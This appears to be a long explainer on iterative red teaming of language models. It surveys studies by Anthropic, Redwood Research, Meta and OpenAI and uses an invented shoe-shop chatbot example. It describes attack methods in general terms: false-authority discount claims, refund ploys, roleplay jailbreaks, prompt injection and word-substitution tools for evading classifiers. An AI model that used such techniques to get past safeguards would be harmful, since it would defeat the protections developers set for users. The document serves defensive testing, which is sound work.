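# Iterative red teaming of language models: how people find model failures, and the limits of speed and scale

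## What iterative red teaming is

Iterative red teaming is a way of testing an AI language model by attacking it, fixing the failures the attacks expose, and attacking the changed model again. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find failures before others do. People who do this are called red teamers, and a model or program that does it is called an automated red teamer.

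Definitions of red teaming differ on whether it includes fixing the flaws it finds. A 2023 US executive order on AI defined it only as structured testing to find flaws. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early large study at the AI company Anthropic, defined it as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. Iterative red teaming includes the fixes, because each new round tests a model that its developer has changed in response to the last one.

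### Why developers have to search for failures

Developers train their models to decline certain requests. Most chatbot makers try to prevent hate speech, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, a trade press report, gives instructions for dangerous weapons and violations of personal privacy as further examples. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025), a long document on how its models should behave, that the models people use do not yet fully match it. Red teamers look for cases where a model behaves differently from how its developer intended.

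A programmer who wants to know when an ordinary program grants a discount can find the line of code that grants it. A language model's code mostly does arithmetic, and the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the model's text looks right. The largest model that Ganguli and colleagues attacked had 52 billion parameters. No single parameter is the rule about discounts. Researchers can make out some of what goes on inside a model, but no known method turns the parameters into a list of the inputs on which it will fail, so people look for failures by trying inputs and seeing what happens.

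Finding failures is harder because a model generates its replies partly at random, so the same message can get a refusal once and compliance the next time. Ganguli and colleagues took advantage of this by showing red teamers two replies at every turn, which gave them twice as many opportunities to catch a bad one.

Preparation alone can fail to prevent abuse. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse, but said afterwards that it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

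### One round, step by step

Suppose an online shoe shop puts a language model on its website to serve customers. The model may take 10% off for members of the loyalty scheme and may give no other discount. (The shop and all its figures are invented.)

A round begins with a decision about what to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public account of how a developer makes this decision. It recommends starting each area of testing with the question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answer is a threat model, a description of who might attack or misuse the system, what they want and what means they have. The threat model depends heavily on the product. For the shoe shop, it is a customer with no technical skill who wants to pay less. OpenAI put the natural sciences and cybersecurity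 near the top of the list for its text model GPT-4, and misleading or biased pictures near the top for its image generator DALL-E 3.

Next the organisers recruit testers and decide which version of the model to give them. Red teamers may be specialists in the subject, professional attackers of AI systems, or crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Ahmad and colleagues explain the trade-off between versions. Testing a model without safeguards reveals its capabilities, but some findings will be obsolete once the safeguards are added. The released product is the most realistic target, but by then users already have it. The organisers then brief the testers on what the model can do, which safeguards exist, which risks matter most and how to write up a finding. A write-up usually includes the full conversation, a category, a severity rating and the reason for that rating. If the aim is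 to discover unknown risks, the organisers keep the instructions loose. A decent briefing also warns testers about what they may have to read. Ganguli and colleagues let their red teamers choose topics they could tolerate. The shop hires five testers for half a day each and gives them the version it plans to launch.

The testers then attack the model. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an input that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey, often text hidden in a web page or file the model reads. A supplier could attack the shop this way through a product description. Most attacks by people are conversations in which the tester reads each reply and adjusts. One tester poses as a member of staff and says a manager has already approved a 40% discount, and the model applies it. She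 runs the same scenario 20 times, and it works 6 times.

Someone then has to judge the outputs. This is easy for the shop, since the rule allows 10% for members and nothing else, but it is often hard. Ahmad and colleagues report that after a campaign, OpenAI's staff first ask whether any existing policy covers an example. If none does, they must write one or change their minds about how the model should behave. Ganguli and colleagues declined to define "harmful" and asked each red teamer to pick the worse of two replies. Participants at a CSET testing workshop agreed that the field had no best practices, and CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* lists what it means to "break" a model as an open question. When there are too many outputs for people to read, developers often use a judge model, a second model that labels each attack a success or a failure, so its errors carry over into the results.

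The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which is ambiguous because it can be the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios. Suppose the shop's testers tried ten scenarios 20 times each, and only the false manager's approval worked, in 6 of its 20 attempts. The success rate is then 3% by attempt (6 of 200) and 10% by scenario (1 of 10). A reader who does not know which figure a developer has published can misread the result by a wide margin.

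Developers can fix a failure in three ways. They can train the model on the successful attacks paired with the right replies, which is called adversarial training. They can add a filter, a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. Or they can change the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) compared filters with safety "baked in" by training. A filter is easy to improve separately from the model, but it uses extra computing power, anyone who obtains the model can remove it, and it makes conversation worse if it flags too many innocent messages. Any of these fixes can make a chatbot too cautious. One that always says it doesn't know how to respond will never offend anyone, but it won't be useful either. The shop adds an instruction that staff never approve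 discounts by chat, and has the model trained on the six failed conversations with corrected endings.

The next step is retesting, which means repeating the old attacks and checking that the model still does its job. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) insist on the second check and say that red teaming is merely "performative" without a loop from findings to verified fixes. In the shop's retest, the false approval worked 0 times in 20. This does not rule out a remaining weakness, because a model that still gave way one time in ten would get through 20 attempts without a failure about 12% of the time. The model also turned down 3 of 20 genuine loyalty members, so the shop has to train it again.

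The last step is to turn the findings into tests that anyone can easily rerun. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like the ones from its red teamers, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the bad ones. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes the same process, in which experts first probe ad hoc and a model then generates hundreds or thousands of variations on what they found. The shop saves its staff-discount conversations, adds a few hundred variants, and runs them all whenever the model changes.

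### The second round

A month later the shop brings in new testers. One of them complains that his parcel came late and asks for a goodwill refund of 40% of the price, without mentioning staff, managers or discounts. The model agrees in 5 of 20 attempts.

The shop loses the same money as before, but its saved tests all still pass because they all involve someone claiming permission for a discount. The first fix taught the model to resist that claim without teaching it that the shop cares about the final price. This time the shop adds a check outside the model that blocks any transaction priced below the permitted level. The check stops many variants of the attack, including ones nobody has thought of. But the model can still promise a refund, and a customer may well hold the shop to it, so a third round would probably start there.

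The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes in *What is Red Teaming?* how Microsoft tested Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4. More than 20 specialists first probed the raw model. Later, more than 50 attacked the product with its safeguards in place, working in weekly sprints and passing their findings to the teams working on measurement and fixes. They started with a list of known risks and still found new ones.

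Coverage is how much of the range of possible failures a test has explored. The shop's first round, for example, covered claims of authority but missed refunds. Adaptation speed is how quickly a newly found kind of failure leads to a tested fix.

### Benchmarks, user feedback and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Because every model answers the same questions, their scores can be compared, whereas results from two red teams with different skills and hours may not be comparable. The weakness of a benchmark is that it doesn't change as models improve. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) argued that models were outgrowing benchmarks of language understanding almost as fast as researchers could write them, and proposed collecting new questions against each new model. A collection of red-teaming prompts also becomes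 a benchmark once it stops changing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes collections of attack prompts that researchers share and reuse, including one with 500 entries.

User feedback costs little and comes from real use. But it arrives after release, and only from people who noticed a failure and minded it. For example, a customer who talks an AI shop assistant into a 40% discount is unlikely to report it.

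Computer security distinguishes red teaming from penetration testing. In the glossary kept by NIST, the US standards institute, penetration testers try to get past a system's security features, while a red team is an authorised group that imitates a likely adversary in order to improve the defence. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) makes a similar distinction, describing a red team as one that models an adversary and maps the weaknesses that matter to that adversary. Language-model red teamers have borrowed the name, but many of them only type messages to a model and never break into anything. Some experts therefore think the work is closer to stress-testing software, CSET notes, and this narrow use of the term leaves out dangers such as theft of the model itself. A programmer who patches a hole in ordinary software can usually show that the old attack no longer works, whereas retraining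 a language model makes a bad reply less likely, and only further testing can show by how much.

### Where the practice comes from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the colour in "red teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. In the Cold War, red came to mean the Soviet Union. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes a game at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, in which a five-man RED team played the Soviet Union against a BLUE team playing the United States and Norway over two afternoons. Computer security adopted the terms, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency had red teams testing classified systems. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) draws on declassified papers to recount the agency's best-known exercise, held in 1997. An NSA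 red team, playing hostile states and using off-the-shelf equipment, got far enough into Defense Department networks to seriously degrade military command systems. The shock led to the creation of the unit that eventually grew into US Cyber Command.

A second source of the repeated rounds is research on language. In secure programming contests, teams built software, broke each other's and fixed the flaws. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, adapted this format to a program that detects offensive messages. Crowdworkers tried to break the program, and the researchers found that the crowdworkers' attacks grew subtler. Nie and colleagues did much the same for a reasoning task and described the person who writes the trick questions as a "white hat" hacker. *Dynabench* (2021) presented a shared platform on which each round starts from the best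 current model. All of these studies tested programs that sort or label text. Xu and colleagues instead had crowdworkers talk to a chatbot and try to goad it into saying something unsafe, much as red teamers do now. Ganguli and colleagues cite this work as their inspiration.

### What the evidence has to answer

People can find failures this way, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what share of the failures they find, how quickly they find them, and whether the fixes last. A red team's report is not enough to establish that share. Perez and colleagues point out that when no test case draws a harmful reply, this is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of cases tried. Speed matters because by the time testers have written up a failure and someone has fixed it, the developer may have changed the underlying system, a limitation that Ahmad and colleagues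 acknowledge in OpenAI's own programme. Fixes may also not last, as with the shoe shop, whose first fix stopped the attack that prompted it but failed against the next one.

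## Controlled experiments with human red teamers

When a second round of red teaming finds fewer failures than the first, the developer cannot easily tell why, because the testers, their instructions and their hours have usually changed along with the model. A controlled experiment keeps the attackers comparable across models, most simply by assigning people to models at random without telling them which one they have. Ganguli and colleagues ran a large and unusually well-documented experiment of this kind at Anthropic in 2022. Its biggest model was far weaker than today's chatbots, but the experiment is still a useful record of what a large group of attackers does.

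### Twelve chatbots and 324 attackers

The red team had 324 members, all in the United States. The researchers recruited 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. The software connected them at random to one of twelve chatbots and did not reveal which. The chatbots came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types.

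The simplest type was a plain language model that received one example conversation, just enough to make it answer like an assistant. The prompted models received fourteen examples of an assistant being helpful, honest and harmless. Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both used a preference model, a separate model that scores replies. In rejection sampling, the chatbot wrote sixteen replies at every turn, and the attacker saw only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. RLHF instead used the preference model during training, to adjust the chatbot's parameters so that its replies scored higher.

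Attackers worked in sets of five conversations. Before each conversation, they wrote a short description of what they planned to try. At every turn, they picked the more harmful of two model replies. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end of each, attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The researchers collected 38,961 attacks this way. They deliberately directed nearly half of them, 17,739, at the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, because the preference model learned to score replies from the choices attackers made in those conversations. The study therefore contains one full cycle of red teaming, in which people attacked the prompted model, the researchers used the results to build the rejection sampling and RLHF models, and people then attacked those models.

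### Two measures that disagree

Ganguli and colleagues measured success in two ways. Attackers gave each of their attacks a self-rating from 0 to 4, and the preference model gave each reply a harmlessness score, which was lower for more harmful replies. Each conversation got the harmlessness score of its worst reply.

The paper's main result is that the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by the harmlessness score, while the plain, prompted and rejection sampling models showed no trend with size. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF models were as hard to attack as the rejection sampling models. However, the self-ratings showed no clear effect of size for any type of model, including RLHF.

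One fairly mundane explanation for the gap is that RLHF trains a model to raise its harmlessness score, so a good score partly shows that the training worked. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they expected this. A bigger model may simply be better at producing whatever the preference model rewards. The self-ratings aren't tied to the training in this way, but they are noisy. They bunch at the two ends of the scale, and someone who struggled to attack a model might give themselves the top rating for getting a mildly bad response. So the self-ratings could be hiding a real improvement with size, and the harmlessness score could be exaggerating one. We can't tell from the experiment how large either effect is.

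The two measures are more consistent for rejection sampling, which was the strongest defence on both. But the researchers thought the models using it often stayed harmless by being evasive. The study did not measure how much less useful this evasiveness made them.

The fourteen-example prompt made little or no difference on either measure. This surprised the researchers, because the same prompt had made models noticeably less toxic in their earlier work, which used a fixed set of test inputs. They suggest the results may differ because fixed inputs are less adversarial than a person who reads each reply and tries again. If so, a developer who relied on the fixed test would have released a safeguard that did almost nothing against people trying to get around it.

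None of the safeguards made a model safe. Attackers counted about 35% of their attempts as successes, averaged over all twelve chatbots, and many conversations still scored very low on harmlessness with both rejection sampling and RLHF.

### What a crowd finds and what it misses

About 50 of the workers, or 15%, produced about 80% of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 attacks each, while the other workers averaged fewer than 30. Workers also differed a lot in skill. To check whether this distorted their comparison of models, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for each attacker's ability, and the main results still held. The concentration of attacks is more of a problem for coverage, since the data mostly reflect what about 50 people thought to try.

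Paying by the set made this problem worse. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so the quickest way to earn more was to finish more sets. Some wrote a fill-in-the-blank request for an insult and sent it repeatedly with a word or two changed. Each version counts as an attack in the total of 38,961, although a developer learns very little from the hundredth one.

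A small group of regular red teamers may find failures faster than a large group of newcomers. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) had each attacker hold a 14-turn conversation with a bot. In a longer write-up of the same work, Xu and colleagues found that the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further message in a conversation, which they attributed to workers finding that particular bot's weak spots. Workers also improved from one task to the next. Those who came back for more tasks had done better than average on their first one, presumably because people like to continue with things they are good at.

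Regulars may not find as many kinds of failure, given the gaps in the 2022 data. The models that Ganguli and colleagues tested had trained partly on computer code, yet nobody in the crowd tried to get harmful code out of them. Anthropic staff who attacked the models informally found that the RLHF model would produce harmful text if they asked it to play a malevolent character. The crowd's nearly 39,000 attempts included none of these roleplay attacks, which almost every hobbyist knew about a few years later. This small comparison is valuable because red teams can rarely check their coverage against failures that somebody else has found.

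Better instructions might have helped. The researchers could have mentioned code, but they kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity and said afterwards that they did not know where to strike the balance. Xu and colleagues found that many of their workers began by swearing at the bot, which existing filters catch easily. When new instructions suggested open questions about sensitive topics instead, the workers wrote fewer offensive messages themselves and got more unsafe replies from the bot. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) similarly reports that changing the instructions given to simulated attackers changed both how many harms they found and which ones. Testers who are told what to look for will find more of it, but they may find fewer failures of other kinds.

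### When reviewers cannot agree that an attack worked

Ganguli and colleagues had three people review each of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. The reviewers used the same 0 to 4 scale as the attackers. The researchers then calculated Fleiss's kappa, a measure of how much more often raters agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

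Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative if they agree less often than that. Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers on the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the scale to success (a 3 or 4) and failure (anything less), kappa rose to 0.49, and it rose to 0.55 when they left out the attacker.

If reviewers call half of all attacks successful, two reviewers who guessed would agree on whether an attack worked half the time. Two reviewers with a kappa of 0.55 would agree about 78% of the time.

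Random assignment makes comparisons between models more reliable, because the same confusion about what counts as a success affects all of them. It doesn't make absolute success rates more reliable. Attackers counted 35% of attempts as successes, but a stricter panel could have reported a much lower figure from the same conversations.

The disagreement comes partly from differences in values and partly from gaps in knowledge. Attackers asked the models for help with weapons and illegal drugs, and the researchers were not sure that the crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. The reviewers also labelled the conversations by topic from a list of twenty. The most common topics were hate speech, discrimination, violence, bullying, and non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating. Of these, attackers did best with non-violent wrongdoing, perhaps because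 it is subtler. Reviewers often used the label "other", which suggests that no fixed list of harms would have covered every attack.

### Attacking the same system after each repair

The earlier experiment by Dinan and colleagues repeated the cycle three times, while the Anthropic study completed it once. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts messages into offensive and safe, on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers earned a point for each offensive message that the classifier labeled safe, up to five points, with two tries per point. After collecting 1,000 messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and had workers attack the new version.

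The average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The attacks were subtler than ordinary abuse from the start. None of the 100 attacks sampled from the first round contained profanity, compared with 13 of 100 offensive messages that people wrote with no classifier to beat. The attacks also used negation and figures of speech almost twice as often as those messages.

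To check whether the classifier had improved only because it had more examples to learn from, Dinan and colleagues trained another version on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages. They compared the two using F1, a score out of 100 that rewards a classifier for catching offensive messages and penalises it for flagging innocent ones. On attack messages that neither version had trained on, the version trained on ordinary messages scored 42 and the one trained on attacks scored 68. So it mattered that the examples came from people trying to break the system.

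Retraining also made the classifier raise many more false alarms on ordinary Wikipedia comments. The final version caught 86% of the offensive comments, up from 82% for the original, but the share of flagged comments that were offensive fell from 85% to 71%. The classifier had become more likely to flag comments in general, which may explain some of the trouble attackers had in the later rounds.

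For chatbots, Xu and colleagues report an even larger improvement. They tested a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters on 180 saved conversations in which people had tried to provoke various bots. Without a filter, it gave a safe reply 55% of the time. The rate was 78% with a filter that used the classifier from Dinan's study, and 94% with a filter trained on the new adversarial conversations. People enjoyed talking to the filtered bot about as much as before. The researchers used a fixed set of conversations so that every bot would face the same test, but this meant nobody could see the improved bot's replies and adjust. The shoe shop's saved tests had the same weakness.

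### Timing the attackers

Success rates depend on how long people try. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, measured the time directly. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and wanted to know whether adversarial training could almost eliminate a system's worst failures. In their deliberately simple task, a language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

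The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 story snippets, then put it through three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote by hand about 1,500 snippets that it misclassified. In the second, GPT-3 rephrased these into about 12,500 more. For the third, the researchers built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements, and contractors used it to write about 4,900 further attacks. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

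Contractors using the tool took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44, but that experiment was small, and the true increase could plausibly be by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned contractors to a classifier each day without saying which it was, so the doubling is unlikely to come from better attackers happening to face the original classifier.

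The gain is real but modest. After three rounds of work, a contractor with the tool could still break the classifier about twice an hour. The tool offset most of what the training had achieved, since breaking the final classifier with it took only slightly longer than breaking the original classifier without it.

Ziegler and colleagues took the attacks that beat the final classifier and tried them on the earlier versions, and most worked there too. The training had therefore fixed some failures without introducing many new ones, and the contractors were mostly finding failures that had been there from the beginning.

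### What happened when the attacks changed

All of these gains are against the kind of attack the system had trained on. The experiments also tested several other kinds of attack, and those results are much weaker.

Dinan and colleagues added a fourth round in which workers could see part of a conversation and had to continue it. The average score went back up from 1.6 to 2.89, higher than in the second round, even though the classifier had by then trained on all three earlier rounds and should have been the hardest target so far. Workers had discovered that, with a conversation to build on, they no longer needed offensive words. In one conversation a person says they cook now and then but prefer to read, and the reply is that reading the menu doesn't count. No classifier that looks at one sentence at a time could identify that reply as offensive. The researchers had to retrain the classifier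 and change how it processed the conversation to make it work reasonably well.

Ziegler and colleagues measured failures that occur without an attacker. Of about 100,000 random story continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of these. The sample was too small to show whether training changed the failure rate in ordinary use, though the result is sometimes read as showing that it had no effect. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true failure rate between about 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000, so training could have halved or doubled the rate without this test detecting it. Measuring very rare failures by random sampling requires enormous samples, which is a large part of why people look for them by attacking.

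A few months later Redwood Research published a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), which said that the first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the tool to produce a continuation with an openly violent death in about 40 minutes. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to let it through. The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a sentence hinting that somebody had been hurt the day before, because their instructions told them to push the classifier's estimate as low as they could while keeping some injury in the text. Since the training data contained few blatant failures, the training did little to remove them.

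In its retrospective, Redwood Research also suspects that the doubled times came partly from the classifier learning to recognise signs of its attackers' methods, without becoming much better at spotting injuries. Text that someone has altered word by word to lower a score tends to read oddly, and a classifier can learn to flag odd text. The training data also included attacks written by hand, so the classifier could have learned the signs of those too, which would explain why the times without the tool also rose. A fair test would have needed attackers using a method absent from the classifier's training data. The fourth round of Dinan's experiment was roughly such a test, and much of the gain disappeared in that round.

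### Twenty rounds instead of three

Three rounds may be too few, as Redwood Research thought. It had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, and many of them had found a simple trick and repeated it. If the researchers had retrained the classifier after every small batch, the tricks would have stopped working and the contractors would have had to look for new ones.

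Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, had already tried something close to this on a different problem. Their model read a paragraph and a sentence and decided whether the sentence followed from the paragraph. They used only ten paragraphs so that many rounds would be feasible. In each round, crowdworkers wrote sentences that they hoped the model would get wrong, other workers checked the answers, and the researchers retrained the model on all the data collected so far. The researchers ran twenty rounds of about 24 hours each.

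Two other groups of workers wrote sentences in parallel, one against a model that never changed and the other with no model to fool. All three groups wrote 550 sentences per round. To compare the results, researchers wrote about 1,000 test sentences on the same ten paragraphs without trying to fool any particular model.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on sentences written with no model to beat performed best. Attacks are odd and difficult examples, and a small number of them doesn't teach a model much. After that the order reversed. By round twenty, the model trained on attacks against its own latest version made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. It also did better than the model trained on attacks against a fixed target. Since the two sets of attacks were about the same size, the advantage seems to come from updating the target, which forces people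 to keep finding new attacks. The workers' sentences became more complex from round to round when the target changed, and stayed much the same when it didn't.

This is the best evidence that repeated rounds are worth the effort. An attack sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, and Wallace and colleagues still judged it better value. But progress was levelling off by round twenty, when the best model scored 84% on the test and people scored 93%. Twenty days of attacks had improved the model on the ten paragraphs used in the experiment, but on two standard collections of similar questions about other texts, it did no better than before the first round.

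That last result is limited evidence, since nobody would train a real product on ten paragraphs. The researchers chose so few so that the attackers could cover them thoroughly. But the result suggests how coverage and lasting gains are connected. The improvement extended to questions that nobody had designed as attacks, but only within the area that people had attacked for twenty days.

### Whether the results apply to current models

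These experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards. The story classifier had about 300 million parameters, too few to learn even from the attacks its makers had collected. Redwood Research found that it still rated more than 99% of a fresh sample of the contractors' tool-assisted attacks as probably harmless. It had stopped such attacks only by blocking anything with the slightest hint of injury, a policy that rejected about a quarter of all harmless continuations. This hardly matters for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but it matters more to a person whose medical question a chatbot refuses to answer.

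Many of the old failures also came from misunderstanding, as when the classifier let through a description of an injury because it did not recognise it as one. Current models understand such sentences easily, and they more often fail because someone has persuaded them to do something they could have recognised as wrong. There is no strong reason to expect training to fix the two problems at the same rate.

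Attacks written against one model seem to lose some of their value when used to train a stronger one. Wallace and colleagues trained a newer, better model on the sentences that people had written to attack their original model. The attacks still helped more than ordinary sentences did, but the advantage was about 3 percentage points, compared with roughly 5 or 6 for the original model.

Few published experiments use human red teamers on recent models, and even fewer repeat the cycle several times. *IH-Challenge* (2026) comes closest to doing so. It concerns the instruction hierarchy, the rules about whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. For example, the shoe shop's discount rule should outrank a customer's demand. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to respect the hierarchy and had 127 remote workers attack the model both with and without this training. The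 workers could refine their attacks as often as they liked.

| Version of GPT-5-Mini | Tasks attacked | Share of tasks broken | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 271 | 36.2% | 33 |
| After training | 265 | 11.7% | 52 |
| After training, with a monitor on its replies | 268 | 7.1% | 43 |

Attempts per broken task are roughly comparable to the contractors' minutes per failure. Before the training, workers made about 90 attempts for every task they broke. Afterwards they made about 450. With the monitor, which has the same model reread each reply and look for violations, they made about 600. The fivefold increase from training is much better than the doubling that Ziegler's team achieved, although attempts and minutes are not quite the same measure.

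The result is encouraging because some earlier concerns don't apply. The attackers were people who adapted, and the target was a modern model. But they attacked tasks from the same collection that the training was built around, so this experiment, like earlier ones, doesn't test the model on unfamiliar tasks. It also can't show whether a second repair would gain as much as the first, because nobody used the successful attacks to train a third version and had the workers attack it.

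A repair to a commercial model can be lost in the next release, because the model also changes in many other ways. This was unlikely in the experiments by Dinan, Wallace and Ziegler, where every new version trained on all the earlier attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which used automated attackers, found that the attack success rate fell from 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.7% for Claude Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% for the minor update that followed. Some of the rise occurred because the update was more willing to answer. It responded to 76% of a matched set of hostile prompts, compared with 56% for Fable 5. After the researchers adjusted for this, the gap between the two under their strongest kind of attack narrowed considerably. The same problem arose with rejection sampling in 2022, when a model that dodged questions looked very safe. The 2026 study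 recommends attacking every version again, one category of harm at a time, because a good result for one release is weak evidence about the next.

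## What developers and government testers report

Most red teaming takes place inside companies preparing to release a product, and these companies rarely assign testers to models at random. The public usually gets a description afterwards of who attacked the model, what they found and what the company changed. These descriptions are like case reports in medicine. They can show that something happened, for example that a chatbot gave expert-level advice on a dangerous subject. They also cover real products and specialist testers, whereas most of the experiments used small models and crowdworkers. But they have no control group, so nobody knows what the same testers would have found if the company had changed nothing.

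### Two red teams on GPT-4

OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to attack GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model. The Frontier Model Forum counts 41 of them, from fields including nuclear risk, economics and healthcare. OpenAI chose the fields partly because earlier language models had shown problems in them and partly because users were becoming more interested in them. It guessed where the risks were highest, had the experts test those areas, and adjusted as results came in. The experts attacked early versions of the model and versions with unfinished safeguards, and OpenAI ran further rounds as it added layers of protection.

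The findings led to more safety research and more testing in key areas. OpenAI reduced many of the risks through technical changes and its rules for users, and acknowledged that some remained. The Forum's summary leaves out the number of rounds, the hours the experts spent and the share of early failures that still worked at the end. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether the search ended because the experts had stopped finding new failures or because the release date had arrived.

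Ahmad and colleagues give more specific examples from OpenAI's work on other models. Testers of the DALL-E image generators found a group of indirect descriptions that got past the safeguards against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before release. Testers of GPT-4o's speech features found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Case reports are useful for failures like this because one recording is enough to prove that the failure exists, and a benchmark would have been unlikely to include it, since few people would have thought to check.

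Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and had its own specialists attack the raw model. It also gave access to a few national-security experts and interviewed them about what they saw. So two companies' red teams searched versions of the same model within a few months of each other, which could have produced an estimate of coverage. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for failures:

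estimated total = (team A's findings × team B's findings) / findings in common

If one team found 40 kinds of failure, the other found 30, and 12 were found by both, the estimated total would be 100. The teams would have found 58 between them and missed about 42. The formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Even a low estimate would be informative, but calculating it requires both lists of findings, and the companies published only summaries.

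### Failures per hour at Meta

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 350 people attacked Meta's chat models over several months. The group included employees, contractors and outside vendors, with specialists in areas such as election fraud, civil rights and cybersecurity. After each exercise, the researchers analysed the conversations and used some of them in further training. They also measured how many prompts per person per hour, on average, drew a reply that violated Meta's rules. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

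A plain count of failures would have been misleading. In one hour, 350 people attacking the repaired model, averaging 0.45 violations each, produce about 158 violations. Ten people attacking the original model, averaging 1.8 each, produce 18. The repaired model would look almost nine times worse because more people had attacked it.

The inverse of this rate is the time it takes to find a failure, which was about 33 minutes before the repairs and 2 hours 13 minutes after them. Time to find is a better measure of progress than a count because it accounts for the size of the team and approximates the time a real attacker would need. Time to the first success has a further advantage over Meta's rate, because a tester who finds one trick and keeps repeating it raises the hourly rate but doesn't change the time to the first success.

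Meta also retested prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, and on average about 90% of them failed against each new version. The hourly rate improved less, falling by only three quarters over several versions. This difference is consistent with testers moving on to new attacks when their old ones stopped working. A company that published only its retest results would therefore give too favourable a picture.

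It isn't clear how much of the fourfold improvement came from red teaming. Between versions, Meta's researchers also collected more human ratings, retrained the models that scored replies for safety, and used other methods to make the chatbot cautious, any of which could have made it harder to attack. The testers may have changed as well. If they ran out of ideas, the rate of successful attacks would have fallen even if the chatbot hadn't improved, and if they became more skilled, the true improvement would be larger than fourfold. Ziegler's team avoided much of this uncertainty by having contractors attack old and new versions during the same period.

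### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft went further by making repeated attacks part of how it trained a model. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle for the Phi-3 family, language models small enough to run on a phone. The developers assembled safety data, trained the model on it and ran benchmarks. A separate red team at Microsoft then attacked the model, in single messages and in longer conversations, and reported its weak areas. The developers collected new data for those areas and repeated the cycle.

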